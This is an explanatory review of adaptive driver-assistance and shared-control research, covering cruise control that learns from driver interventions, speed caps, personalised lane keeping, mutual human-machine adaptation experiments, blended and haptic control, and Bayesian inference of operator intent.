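The algorithm's averaging step probably explains part of the difficulty. Suppose an accidental press takes the car from 70 to 90 km/h. The profile speed for that stretch is then about 80 km/h on the next drive. If the driver brakes to exactly 70 on every drive, the profile speed falls to 75, then 72.5, then 71.25. Averaging therefore slows the correction of mistakes as well as the learning of new habits. Braking also switches the cruise control off each time, so correcting the error takes more effort than the accidental press that caused it.

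An earlier study on real roads gives an idea of how many interventions are unsuitable for learning. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. The cars had production cruise control, which does not learn. After each intervention, drivers recorded a voice note about what they had done and why. The usable data, from 17 people, contain 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes.

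With every driver weighted equally, personal preference accounted for 53.7% of the interventions, so a system that treated every intervention as a preference would be wrong nearly half the time. Another 27.7% were responses to traffic situations that the system can't handle, such as braking for a red light, and 12.3% corrected wrong data, such as a vehicle the sensors had missed or a misread speed limit. Only 2.3% were unintentional, but there were still 77 of these in 165 drives, or almost one every two drives.

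The obvious remedy is to classify interventions before learning from them. *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026), a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with Porsche, uses the annotated commutes to develop software that sorts interventions by reason, so that drivers don't have to explain them. According to Schwager and colleagues, neural networks can separate the interventions that a situation required from the voluntary ones, which should keep most interventions at red lights out of the driver's profile.

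Accidental presses are likely to be harder to detect. The commuting data contain only 77 examples, and an accidental press may look much like a deliberate one. The researchers asked for voice notes because earlier work had found it difficult to infer a driver's reasons from vehicle data alone. A classifier will therefore make mistakes, and it seems better for it to discard too many presses than too few, because drivers can repeat a preference the system ignored more easily than they can undo what it learned from an accidental press.

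### Whether the preference is stable, and whose it is

A deliberate intervention may still reflect a passing need. A driver may take bends faster than usual when late for work, or more slowly when a child is asleep in the car. Drivers also correct the cruise control in some curves but not in similar ones, so Schwager recommends changing the speed only at particular places where the driver consistently intervenes, rather than learning a general rule such as "this driver likes faster curves".

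Requiring repetition would also filter out most accidental interventions. Suppose a system divides a 25.6 km commute (the average length in the study) into 200 m stretches, and changes the speed on a stretch only if the driver intervened there on at least two of five morning drives. At the rate observed in the study, five drives would contain about 2.3 accidental interventions. If each is independent and equally likely to occur anywhere on the route, the chance that two fall on the same stretch on different days is about 1.7%. The system would learn more slowly, however, because a driver with a real preference would have to express it at least twice.

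Repetition can't replace classification, though. A driver who meets a red light at the same junction on most mornings would appear to have a consistent wish to stop there. Repetition is also better evidence of habit than of preference. Someone who brakes late at the same roundabout every day because they aren't paying attention would appear just as consistent, but may not want the car to brake late too.

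The most direct way to distinguish a habit from a preference is to ask the driver. After a drive, the car could report that the driver usually takes a certain bend at 80 km/h and offer to do this automatically. Answering requires some attention, but not while the car is moving. The users in Oppermann's spreadsheet experiment accepted adaptations on similar terms.

Even a stable preference may not apply to other people who use the same system. In the commuting study, six of the 17 drivers made over 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower speed limit. Schwager and colleagues conclude that these six would benefit if the system decelerated later, and that most of the others would not. If two people share a car and the system doesn't distinguish between them, it may learn a compromise that suits neither, or keep undoing one person's corrections in response to the other's.

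A profile can fail badly when it is used for the wrong person, as an example from outside driving shows. In *X2T*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) developed a typing interface for people who cannot use a keyboard, which learns from its user's corrections. They tested one version on recorded handwriting from 60 people. A model trained on one writer recognised 99.5% of that writer's characters but less than 4% of the characters written by three others, which is no better than guessing among the 27 possible characters. Driving profiles probably differ much less than handwriting does, so the failure would be milder but harder to notice.

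### Whether the system may do what the operator wants

Some of the most consistent preferences are for illegal behavior. In the commuting study, adjusting the speed on a straight road was the most common intervention based on preference, at 25.6% of all interventions. In 64.1% of these cases the driver used the lever to set a speed slightly above the legal limit, and in another 21.0% exceeded the limit with the accelerator. The driver therefore chose to speed on a straight road in roughly a fifth of all interventions. Two of the 17 drivers never set a speed above the limit.

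With the production cruise control, the driver has to choose to speed each time, but the learning version can repeat the speeding on later drives. If a driver speeds once on an empty road, the car might speed by itself the following week. The driver is still legally responsible, even though speeding has become the car's routine behaviour.

A hard limit on the learned speed would prevent this. It has to apply to the finished profile and not only to the driver's inputs, because the algorithm also extends interventions backwards and smooths the result. Otherwise, an intervention just after a sign that raises the limit could produce a speed above the old limit just before the sign. Drivers were trying to accelerate before the higher limit began in 68.8% of the interventions that changed the timing of acceleration or braking around speed limits.

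Such a cap has two drawbacks. Drivers who want to speed will keep intervening, so the system will seem to have stopped learning from them. The cap also depends on the car having the correct speed limit. About 5% of interventions corrected a misread sign or an outdated map, and if the car has a limit of 50 km/h recorded where the real limit is 70, the cap will block a legitimate correction. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since the driver can still press the accelerator. If a manufacturer does want to allow a margin above the limit, an explicit setting would be better than having the system learn the margin from drivers' behaviour.

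### When the operator does nothing

An operator who doesn't intervene may approve of what the machine is doing or may not be paying attention, as with the cyclists who stop pressing the shift button. The Porsche algorithm leaves the profile unchanged wherever the driver didn't intervene. Other methods treat the lack of intervention as approval and reinforce whatever the machine did.

The typing interface of Gao and colleagues takes the second approach. It shows the user several words, uses a webcam image to estimate which one the user is looking at, and types that word. If the user deletes the word, the system records a mistake; otherwise it records a success. This assumes that people delete wrong words and keep correct ones, which was true of 98.6% of interactions in a study with 12 participants. The learning interface was more accurate than a fixed one for 10 of the 12.

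Typing is a favourable case, however, because a wrong word is easy to see and the researchers had told participants which word to select. The error is less obvious when a car drives 5 km/h slower than the driver would like, and a driver who is thinking about something else may have no opinion about the speed.

Some evidence suggests that drivers who don't intervene are content. In the commuting study, 13 of the 17 drivers agreed that they were satisfied with the system outside the situations where they had intervened, three were neutral and one disagreed. But these drivers already knew the system and the route, had been told to intervene whenever they felt the need, and spent the week explaining their corrections aloud. They were probably more attentive than ordinary customers. Schwager and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that people new to the system had to get used to it before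 they began correcting it, so a lack of interventions in the first few days may only show caution.

It therefore seems safer not to assume that an uneventful drive confirms the profile. A car that already monitors the driver's gaze could use the data better by ignoring stretches where the driver was looking away from the road, although people can also watch the road without thinking about their speed.

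As a measure of success, the number of interventions has the same appeal and the same weakness. Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied (a rank correlation of −0.60), and all 17 said they would be happier if they had to intervene less. But these drivers all used the same fixed system, so the correlation doesn't show that every change that reduces interventions would make drivers happier. Making the pedals or the lever more awkward to use would also reduce interventions.

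### Showing the profile and undoing mistakes

Operators can only correct a bad profile if they know it exists. Participants in the simulator study most often criticised the learning system for the lack of explanation of its behaviour. The display could show 70 km/h as both the legal limit and the set speed while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier intervention. Participants would have liked an icon or a short text to explain this. Schwager and colleagues warn that drivers may otherwise feel unsafe, and recommend telling customers explicitly that the system learns from their interventions.

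A visible profile also makes a reset more useful. Riders can use an app to delete what their Shimano gearshift has learned, which is probably enough for a bicycle. But a car may have learned speeds for dozens of places, only one of which is wrong, and a driver shouldn't have to give up the rest to fix it. A command that restores the default speed on the current stretch would be much quicker than retraining the system with the pedals, and it couldn't be mistaken for a reaction to traffic.

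### Limiting a personalised lane-keeping controller

The speed cap is a simple limit on one number. Steering is harder to limit, because whether a setting is safe depends on the curve, the speed and the other settings. Kim and colleagues' lane-keeping method, which learns from recordings of one driver's manual steering, limits personalisation at three points.

The method first excludes any recording in which the driver broke predefined safety limits. It then rejects any candidate controller that would aim more than 60 cm from the lane centre in any of the recorded curves, and penalises candidates that come within 25 cm of the lane boundary. The method is Bayesian, which here means that it generates many plausible controllers, favours those that reproduce the recordings well, and uses their average settings in the car instead of choosing the one controller that fits the driver best.

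To apply the penalty, the software simulates each candidate controller in every recorded curve and finds the smallest gap, c, between the vehicle and the lane boundary. If c is less than 25 cm, the curve adds ((0.25 − c)/0.25)² to the candidate's safety cost J, with c in metres, so a car that touches the boundary adds 1. The method then multiplies the candidate's weight by e^(−225J), which makes the limit soft at first but strict within a few centimetres. A candidate whose gap falls to 24 cm in one curve keeps about 70% of its weight, but at 22 cm it keeps about 4%, and at 20 cm about 0.01%.

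For the first of the two drivers, 79.3% of plausible controllers came within 25 cm of the boundary in at least one of the 16 curves. The penalty reduced this to 29.1%, mainly by shortening the look-ahead distance at high speed. A controller that aims further ahead turns into the curve earlier and passes closer to the inside edge.

Adjusting many candidate controllers instead of a single best fit adds the most clearance where the recordings leave the most doubt about how close the car will come to the edge. In a curve with a radius of 120 m at 60 km/h, the best-fitting controller already left a gap of 27.2 cm, so a penalty applied only to that controller hardly changed it. But 17% of the plausible controllers came too close in the same curve, and reducing their weight moved the average controller another 3 cm from the edge. In a slower curve, where only 0.1% came too close, almost nothing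 changed.

This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but it offers less protection against a driver with a clear and consistent bad habit. Kim and colleagues show that the penalty can move each setting by at most an amount proportional to the uncertainty about that setting. If the recordings determine a setting precisely, the penalty can change it only slightly. The first two limits would have to stop a driver who always cuts corners to the same extent, so it matters a lot where the designer sets them.

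The researchers then tested the controllers with hardware in the loop, which means connecting real control equipment to a simulated vehicle. The controller ran on a separate computer and turned a motorised steering wheel in place of the driver, and the wheel's measured angle steered the simulated car. They tested each driver's controller five times on each of the three left turns they had not used for fitting.

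The controller needed less than 27 microseconds of each 10-millisecond control cycle. Although the wheel followed its commands with a delay of about 130 milliseconds, the car was typically only 1 to 6 cm off the predicted path and never came closer than 45 cm to the lane boundary. In all three turns, both personalised controllers reproduced their driver's path better than a generic one did. For the second driver, the typical error fell from 16–19 cm to 10–11 cm. For the first, it fell from 17.5 to 10.6 cm in one turn but only from 13.6 to 13.0 cm in another.

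These tests show that the controller works with a real steering wheel and its delays, but they provide less evidence about the safety penalty. The first driver's controller had needed the penalty on two fast curves, with radii of 120 m (at 66 km/h) and 130 m (at 70 km/h). The hardest hardware test was an easier turn, with a radius of 140 m at 65 km/h, and the researchers didn't run the controller without the penalty on the hardware for comparison. They tested only two drivers, only left turns, and no speeds or curves outside the range of the recordings. No driver judged whether the result was pleasant.

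The method is also slow. The full computation for the first driver took 179 hours on an ordinary graphics card, although the results after 30 hours were nearly identical. The finished controller doesn't change during driving, which helps with safety checks because a manufacturer could test each new profile before it reaches the car.

### When people adapt to an adaptive machine

All these checks assume that the operator's behaviour expresses a preference the machine did not help create. That assumption is reasonable for the first few drives but becomes less reasonable the longer the operator uses the system.

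Gao and colleagues tested this with their typing interface. They gave the learning version eye images recorded while people used the fixed version. It performed worse on these than on images recorded while people used the learning version. The fixed version did worse than the learning one on that second set, so people had adjusted to the learning version in particular rather than becoming easier to read in general. The learning version had also adjusted to them, and both adjustments helped.

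Mutual adaptation can also favour the machine. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this in three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people recruited online. A participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between −1 and 1, while the machine chose a number m that the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, which depended on both numbers, and the participant had to keep the bar as small as possible. The costs were:

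- Person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- Machine: ½m² − hm + h²

The person's cost is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when both numbers are 0, so their objectives differ but are not completely opposed. To find the machine's best response to a given h, we set the derivative of its cost with respect to m to zero, which gives m − h = 0. The second derivative is 1, which is positive, so the machine's cost is lowest when it copies the person, with m = h. The same calculation gives the person's best response, h = m/3 − 2/15.

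In Experiment 1, the machine repeatedly moved its action, m, some fraction of the way towards the participant's action, h. The researchers varied this fraction from 0 to 1. At 0, the machine stayed at m = −0.2, and participants settled near their best response, which is also −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. At 1, the machine immediately copied every movement, so the participant effectively controlled both numbers. Putting m = h into the participant's cost gives (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2, and participants moved to about that point. They did better at 1 than at 0 because they could lead the machine.

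In Experiment 2, the machine adapted to how the person responded. It followed a rule of the form m = Lh plus a constant, starting with L = 1. It played pairs of 20-second trials that differed only in the constant, and measured r, the change in h for each unit of change in m. The machine's cost is lowest when m − h + r(2h − m) = 0, which gives a new slope of L = (1 − 2r)/(1 − r). In theory, the first measurement should be r = −0.2, which raises L to about 1.17. But people respond differently to the new rule, so the machine has to measure again. After ten rounds, play had shifted towards the predicted end point, where L is about 1.35 and each side's expectation of the other is correct. The shift was statistically significant for the slopes but not for the actions. The shift favoured the person at the machine's expense.

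In Experiment 3, the machine again used m = Lh, but it now compared its own cost in trials with slightly different values of L and moved L in whichever direction reduced that cost. Play shifted from around h = m = 0.2 towards h = m = 0, the machine's optimum. With m = Lh, the person's cost contains the term (2/15 − 22L/75)h. At L = 5/11 this term disappears and the person's cost is lowest at h = 0, which is also the machine's optimum.

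The table lists the predicted outcomes, with costs calculated from the two formulas.

| Situation | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, machine stays still | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Experiment 1, machine copies at once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Experiment 2, end point | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Experiment 3, end point | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
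| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

Participants in the third experiment responded rationally to the rule they faced, and no other cursor position would have made the bar smaller. The machine had changed what their choices led to. To do this, it needed only information about how its own cost changed as they responded, not their cost function.

The final slopes in the third experiment still differed significantly from 5/11. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the best possible, but with 20 people, that doesn't prove the costs were equal. The setting was also very artificial: participants controlled one number for less than 15 minutes, couldn't see what the machine was doing, and couldn't switch it off. A driver has more time, can see what the machine is doing and can switch it off, and would probably resist a large change. A small change might go unnoticed,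 and the person's loss in the third experiment was small. The bar participants saw showed the square root of the cost, so it was only about 10% taller at the machine's optimum than at the starting point.

A manufacturer might well train a system to reduce interventions, energy use or brake wear, though none would set out to make drivers uncomfortable. Each of these goals overlaps with the driver's interests but doesn't fully match them. A system that experimented with its own behaviour and kept whatever reduced interventions would be using much the same method as the machine in the third experiment.

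### An algorithm that finds the person's optimum

Two of the same researchers later showed that a similar method can work in the person's favour. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the machine has no cost function of its own and tries to minimise the person's instead. It has no access to that function, so it uses the person's actions.

In the simplest version, the cost is ½h² + ½m², so the best outcome is h = m = 0, but only the person can see the cost. The machine starts with a guess for both numbers and improves it in rounds of two trials. In one trial, it holds m at its current guess, and the person's choice of h becomes the new guess for h. In the other, it moves m by the same amount as the person moves h, so the person can pull the machine towards a better value. The value of m where they stop becomes the new guess for m.

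Suppose the guesses are h = 0 and m = 0.6. If the machine moves with the person, then m = h + 0.6. The cost is lowest at h = −0.3, which brings m down to 0.3. The person accepts a worse position for h because it improves m. The machine then adopts m = 0.3, and in the next round the person can pull it to 0.15. In theory, the error in m halves every round.

Isa and colleagues also tested this version with 80 participants, ten for each of eight starting guesses. They used 20 participants for each version in which one or both sides controlled two numbers. The machine's guesses consistently approached the optimum within ten rounds, much as they had in the simulations.

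This is a good reply to the third experiment because it shows that mutual adaptation does not have to steer people to the machine's optimum. The outcome depends on what the designer makes the machine pursue. But the algorithm relies on strong assumptions: the person must know their own cost perfectly, keep the same cost throughout, and respond to each rule in the best possible way. The researchers prescribed the cost and displayed it continuously, whereas a driver has no display of how satisfied they are.

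The researchers also checked that participants were paying attention at the beginning, middle and end of the experiment, and excluded anyone who failed a check five times. An adaptive co-pilot can't exclude inattentive operators. It would also have to vary its behaviour deliberately to measure how the operator reacts. This is harmless with a cursor but needs tight limits in a car. Isa and colleagues suggest exoskeletons as a realistic next test, because people are known to minimise the energy they use in walking, and researchers can measure that energy.

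### Behaviour after long use

Suppose an operator has used an adaptive co-pilot for a year and now rarely intervenes. The machine may have found what the operator wanted, as in the 2025 algorithm, or the operator may have settled for the best available response to a machine with a different goal, as in Chasnov's third experiment. In both cases the behaviour becomes stable and the operator has no reason to change it. The system helped to produce this behaviour, so it is not independent evidence of what the operator wanted.

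An estimate that has stopped changing may still apply only to the conditions in which it was made. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes an experiment in which a robot assisted 20 people while estimating the cost functions behind their movements. For a typical participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds. However, it describes how the person acts with the robot's help, which may differ from how they would act with another kind of help or none.

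The experiment alternated assisted and unassisted trials, and a car could do something similar by occasionally returning to its default settings. If the driver soon makes the same corrections as before, the profile probably still reflects a real preference. If the driver doesn't notice the difference, the preference may have faded or never have been strong.

Even this comparison isn't free of the machine's influence, because people can keep what they learned from it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which some participants learned from machine players and later participants learned from earlier ones. Four generations on, the groups that had included machine players still played more like the machine than groups that had never included one. Driving habits may not spread this way, but after a year of being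 driven through a bend at 80 km/h, a driver could plausibly come to see that speed as normal.

The best evidence of what an operator originally wanted comes from before the system had much influence, so it makes sense to keep the early interventions and any explicit settings without letting newer data overwrite them. If the current profile has drifted far from these records, the system can show the operator both versions and ask which they prefer. The operator may well choose the new one. People change their minds, and a preference acquired by using a machine can still be real, but the operator should confirm it.

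## Dividing control between operator and system

Even after an operator has confirmed their profile, designers must still decide how much control to give the system. A car that has correctly learned its driver's preferred speed for a bend could set that speed itself, push back against the driver's foot when they go faster, or do nothing until the car is about to leave the road. Researchers have tested several ways of dividing control, but mostly with fixed systems or ones that react to what the operator is doing at the moment. Using a learned profile changes some of the results, particularly when the system has to guess where the operator wants to go.

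### Traded control

In traded control, only one party is in charge of a function at a time. The division can be permanent, as when cruise control handles the speed and the driver steers. Farhadi and colleagues describe a similar division in robotics, where the person moves a robot's hand into position while the robot turns the hand and sets its grip strength. Control of a single function can also pass back and forth, as in the Porsche cruise control.

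The main advantage of giving control to one party at a time is clarity. If only one party controls the speed, the operator can know who chose it, and two sensible commands never combine into a bad one. The weak point is the switch from one party to the other. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) describes pilots of highly automated aircraft asking "How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?" One automatic system sometimes took precedence over another, so the aircraft's behaviour could seem unpredictable, and a pilot who had only been monitoring was badly prepared to step in.

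A system that trades control also needs a rule for when to switch, and one recent rule uses the operator's emotional state. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people operated two pairs of robot arms. In each pair, the person moves one arm by hand and the other copies it to do the work. Software estimates the person's emotional state from video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. If the estimated probability of fatigue, frustration, stress or sadness stays above a threshold for one second, the system takes over one pair and leaves the other to the person. The hand-held arm in the pair it takes over also moves, so the person can feel that the system is in control. The system then finishes its task even if the person's mood improves, unless they stop it or an error occurs.

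Compared with manual control, the assistance increased "productive" states (focused or happy) by up to 39.7%, but task performance stayed about the same. Mood seems a reasonable cue for offering help, but it is a poor one for deciding who should be in control, because an operator can be frustrated while doing the right thing or happy just before a collision.

### Blended control and its classic failure

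In blended control, both parties act on the same function at once, and the system combines their inputs into one command. The usual formula is

u = (1 − α)·u_operator + α·u_system

where u is the command the machine receives and α is the system's share of control. At α = 0 the operator has full control, and at α = 1 the system does. If the driver asks for 80 km/h, the system asks for 70 and α is 0.3, the car does 77. Because α can change continuously, control can shift gradually, without a sudden handover. Farhadi and colleagues note that designers can adjust α to the system's confidence about what the operator wants, or to the distance from an obstacle.

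Averaging two safe steering directions can produce an unsafe one, whereas a speed between two acceptable speeds is usually acceptable. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the operator steers 10° left while the system steers 10° right. With α = 0.5, the command is 0.5 × (−10°) + 0.5 × 10° = 0°, and the vehicle drives into the obstacle, although either party alone would have avoided it. Unequal shares do not necessarily help. If the vehicle must turn by at least 6° to get past, every α between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to a collision.

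Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk in SAPS, their system for combining a person's commands with those of a pretrained robot model. They compared three rules for setting α, without telling participants which one was active. In all three, the robot model has full control while the person does nothing.

- **Takeover:** any input from the person sets α to 0, so this is really traded control.
- **Even blend:** any input sets α to 0.5.
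- **Agreement-based blend:** α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The more the commands agree, the larger the model's share.

Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them did two more on a real robot arm. The robot model alone scored 8.3% on the real arm and no higher in simulation. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
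|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Even blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blend | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

The model helped this much even though it nearly always fails alone. The person mainly gets it past the point where it goes wrong, and gave input less than half of the time. All three rules significantly improved on the person alone on the real arm, but only the agreement-based blend did in simulation. The even blend probably failed there because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's, and two equal and opposite commands cancel out. The researchers compared each rule only with the person alone, so the table is weak evidence for ranking the rules. It does suggest that blending has no general advantage over letting the person take over.

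The agreement-based rule handles direct opposition well. If the person commands the opposite direction to the model, cos θ is −1 and the model's share falls to about 0.2%. At a right angle, cos θ is 0 and the rule blends the two commands evenly, which Zhou and colleagues warn can lead to hitting obstacles. When the disagreement is smaller, the model can override the person. Two forward movements that point 10° left and 10° right of an obstacle are only 20° apart, so the formula treats them as near agreement and gives the model 99.6% of the control. The robot would pass the obstacle on the model's side. If the commands were steering angles of −10° and +10° instead of directions of movement, the formula would treat them as complete opposites and follow the person. A designer could therefore reverse which of them has control by changing how the software represents a command.

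SAPS does not blend commands to the robot's gripper, because the only commands are open and close, and an average of the two would be meaningless. Instead, the person's choice holds for a time (5 seconds on the real arm) before the model can change it. Similar choices in vehicles, such as which exit to take or whether to overtake, probably also suit traded control better, even where the system blends the steering within a lane.

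Better performance doesn't always make people want to share control. Zhou and colleagues also tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm he worked 15.5% faster with assistance and succeeded equally often, but he reported a higher workload with all three rules and preferred to control the arm alone. He had no training with SAPS, and one person's preference may not be typical. Still, an experienced pilot might react the same way to a co-pilot that helps with something they already do well.

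### Forces felt through the stick or wheel

In haptic shared control, the operator and the system act on the same physical control, such as a stick, wheel or pedal, and the operator feels the system's input as a force. Flemisch and colleagues, working largely at NASA, based a design for vehicles with this kind of control on a horse and its rider. They compare a cyclist and a mounted policeman crossing a crowded park. The cyclist has to stop to read a map, while the policeman can look elsewhere as he rides because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and he can feel what it is doing through the reins and saddle.

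On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse finds its own way while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle, but the rider stays in contact and can tighten the reins at any time. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that these may be the two ends of a continuum. In the blending formula, tightening the reins lowers α and loosening them raises it. The rider can adjust the reins by hand without looking at a display. In the proposed vehicle, the operator might take back the lead by gripping the stick firmly. If its route was uncertain, the vehicle would become more cautious, much as a horse slows down and tries to get its rider's attention.

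This would restore information that some cockpits have lost. Flemisch and colleagues point out that the control sticks in Airbus aircraft are spring-loaded and give pilots feedback only about their own inputs, so pilots can't feel what the automation or the other pilot is doing. If the stick moved under the system's commands, the operator could notice a disagreement before it had much effect on the vehicle's path.

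If the operator and the system try to steer around an obstacle in opposite directions, equal forces on the steering wheel still leave it pointing straight ahead. But the operator can feel the opposition and push harder or give way. Flemisch and colleagues also consider a "teeter-totter" design, which would make it difficult for both parties to contribute equally, so control would tend to shift to one of them. This seems better than a perfectly smooth transition when the choice is between left and right.

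A firm grip is a quick and natural way to take control, but people also grip things when they are frightened, so a startled operator might take over by accident. This may be acceptable in a car on an open road, but it could be dangerous in an aircraft recovering from a dive.

The comparison with horses also covers learning. In a conventional vehicle only the operator adapts, whereas a horse gradually gets used to its rider. Flemisch and colleagues thought a vehicle might eventually adapt to its operator too, but suggested that early versions might have to concentrate on physical control. They also described how a horse becomes increasingly rigid and may start to ignore commands if its rider handles it inconsistently. An adaptive co-pilot could develop a similar fault if it learned from inconsistent interventions and began to treat them all as noise.

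The 2003 paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments. Researchers later built prototypes, which *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* compares with a system called Conduct-by-Wire. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver delegates whole manoeuvres to the automation through a special interface, so the two cooperate more on choosing manoeuvres than on steering. This probably takes less effort than continuous contact through a stick, but it gives the driver less influence over how the car carries out a manoeuvre.

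Surgery offers some experimental support for sharing control through forces. *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes a robot that tracks the user's gaze and shares the work of drilling into bone. When the robot has most of the control, it adds force to drill at a set speed. Shared control did better on safety and ergonomics than full control by either the robot or the human. The robot enforces safety limits even when the surgeon has control, which seems a sensible precaution for vehicles too.

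### Acting only at a safety boundary

A system can also intervene only when the machine approaches a limit, such as a minimum altitude. This requires a definition of unsafe states, but no profile of the operator or estimate of where they want to go. It also avoids most everyday conflicts between operator and system. Honda's second self-balancing motorcycle works roughly this way.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of such a system, Guardrails, on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. When the aircraft nears a limit, the software reduces the pilot's share of control and blends in commands from a backup controller that steers away from the limit. In one test, the pilot tried to push through the altitude limits. The system resisted, but the aircraft bobbed gently up and down for about 50 seconds.

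The bobbing came from a loop between the pilot and the blending rule. As the aircraft approached the limit, the backup controller gained a larger share of control and moved the aircraft away. That gave control back to the pilot, who pushed towards the limit again. The engineers could have reduced the bobbing by cutting the pilot's authority more sharply near the limit or by using a stronger backup manoeuvre. They did neither, because keeping adequate pilot control near the limit was a high priority for them.

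This was probably a reasonable choice for a mild oscillation that a test pilot was causing on purpose, but it might not be for an ordinary pilot who didn't know why the aircraft was moving. How late a boundary system may act, and how much force it may use in an emergency, are separate questions about overriding the operator. Such a system offers very little as a way of dividing routine control, because it can prevent some accidents but does none of the everyday work people would want an adaptive co-pilot to do.

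### Inferring where the operator wants to go

To help before the machine reaches a limit, the system has to know what the operator is trying to do. A common method is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | observation) ∝ P(observation | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the system gave the goal before the latest observation. P(observation | goal) is how likely that observation would be if the operator had this goal. The system multiplies the two for every possible goal and rescales the products to add up to 1. The rescaled values are the priors for the next observation.

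In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) used this method at Amazon to help people take objects out of a box with a remote robot arm. The system starts with equal probabilities for six possible targets, then updates them according to where the person is looking and which way they push the joysticks. It reacts to the current attempt and keeps no record of what the person usually picks.

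The system's share of control depends on how certain it is about the person's target. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the target probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided by its maximum. The result, Ĥ, is 1 when all targets are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The controller weights the distance to the position the person is asking for by Ĥ and the distances to the possible targets by 1 − Ĥ, then looks for a movement that keeps these weighted distances small. At first the person has full control, and the robot takes over as the target becomes clearer.

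Genua and colleagues tested this with 20 people against two existing methods. The first weighted all the targets by distance, and the second was given the correct target in advance but helped only once the robot's hand was close to it. The new method took 4.4 seconds per object on average, compared with 24.7 seconds for the first and 11.2 seconds for the second. It also required at least 60% less joystick input. On average, it reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds.

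The new system was faster than the second method, even though it had to work out the target for itself. Helping early apparently mattered more than having the target specified in advance. However, participants didn't rate the new system significantly higher than the second method on any question, including how much they felt in control. The study also didn't include people working without assistance, or test gaze and joystick movements separately. Participants picked objects in a prescribed order, so they had little reason to change their minds halfway, which is when a system that commits early is most likely to get in the way.

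The method is closer to simple blending than it may appear. Genua and colleagues measure distances as squares and give both parts of the objective the same basic weight. Without the limits on speed and position, the best position would therefore be

p = Ĥ·p_operator + (1 − Ĥ)·(average of the targets, weighted by probability)

This is the blending formula with α = 1 − Ĥ. Suppose the system has narrowed six possible targets to two equally likely objects. Ĥ is then log 2/log 6, or 0.39, so the system has 61% of the control and pulls the hand towards a point midway between the two objects. This does little harm when the objects are groceries in a box, because the operator's next glance will probably show which one they want. But if a car used this method at a fork and couldn't determine which branch the driver wanted, it would steer towards the barrier between them. The method's minimum distance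 from known obstacles should prevent the collision, but it doesn't determine which branch to take. For such choices, it seems better for the system to wait, or to help with only one goal at a time.

### How a learned habit slows the recognition of an exception

A profile can improve these guesses. If a driver has turned left at a junction on 99 of the last 100 mornings, the system could start with a 99% probability of a left turn instead of 50%. On most mornings, it will then recognize the driver's intention sooner. But when the driver wants to turn right, it will take longer, because it needs more evidence to outweigh the starting estimate.

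When there are two possible goals, Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by how many times more likely the observation is under one goal than under the other. Suppose each observation, such as a glance to the right or a slight movement of the wheel, is twice as likely if the driver wants to turn right as if they want to turn left. With an even prior, one observation moves the odds of a right turn from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. With a 90% prior for left, the odds start at 1:9 and reach 8:9 after three observations (47%) and 16:9 after four (64%). With a 99% prior for left, they start at 1:99 and take seven observations to reach 128:99 (56%).

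A system should usually be more than 50% confident before it acts. The table gives the number of observations needed, assuming that on an ordinary day each one favours the usual goal by the same 2 to 1 ratio.

| Prior for the usual goal | Exception passes 50% | Exception passes 95% | Usual goal passes 95% on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 99% | 7 | 11 | 0 |

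If the system gets one useful observation every half second, its estimate reaches 50% three seconds later with a 99% prior than with an even one. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 83 m in that time.

If the driver turns left 99% of the time, a 99% prior gives the best guesses on average. But all the delay falls on the exceptional days, when the driver may be diverting around an accident or taking someone to hospital and least wants a co-pilot that holds to the usual route. The prior may also be too strong if the system itself helped to form the habit.

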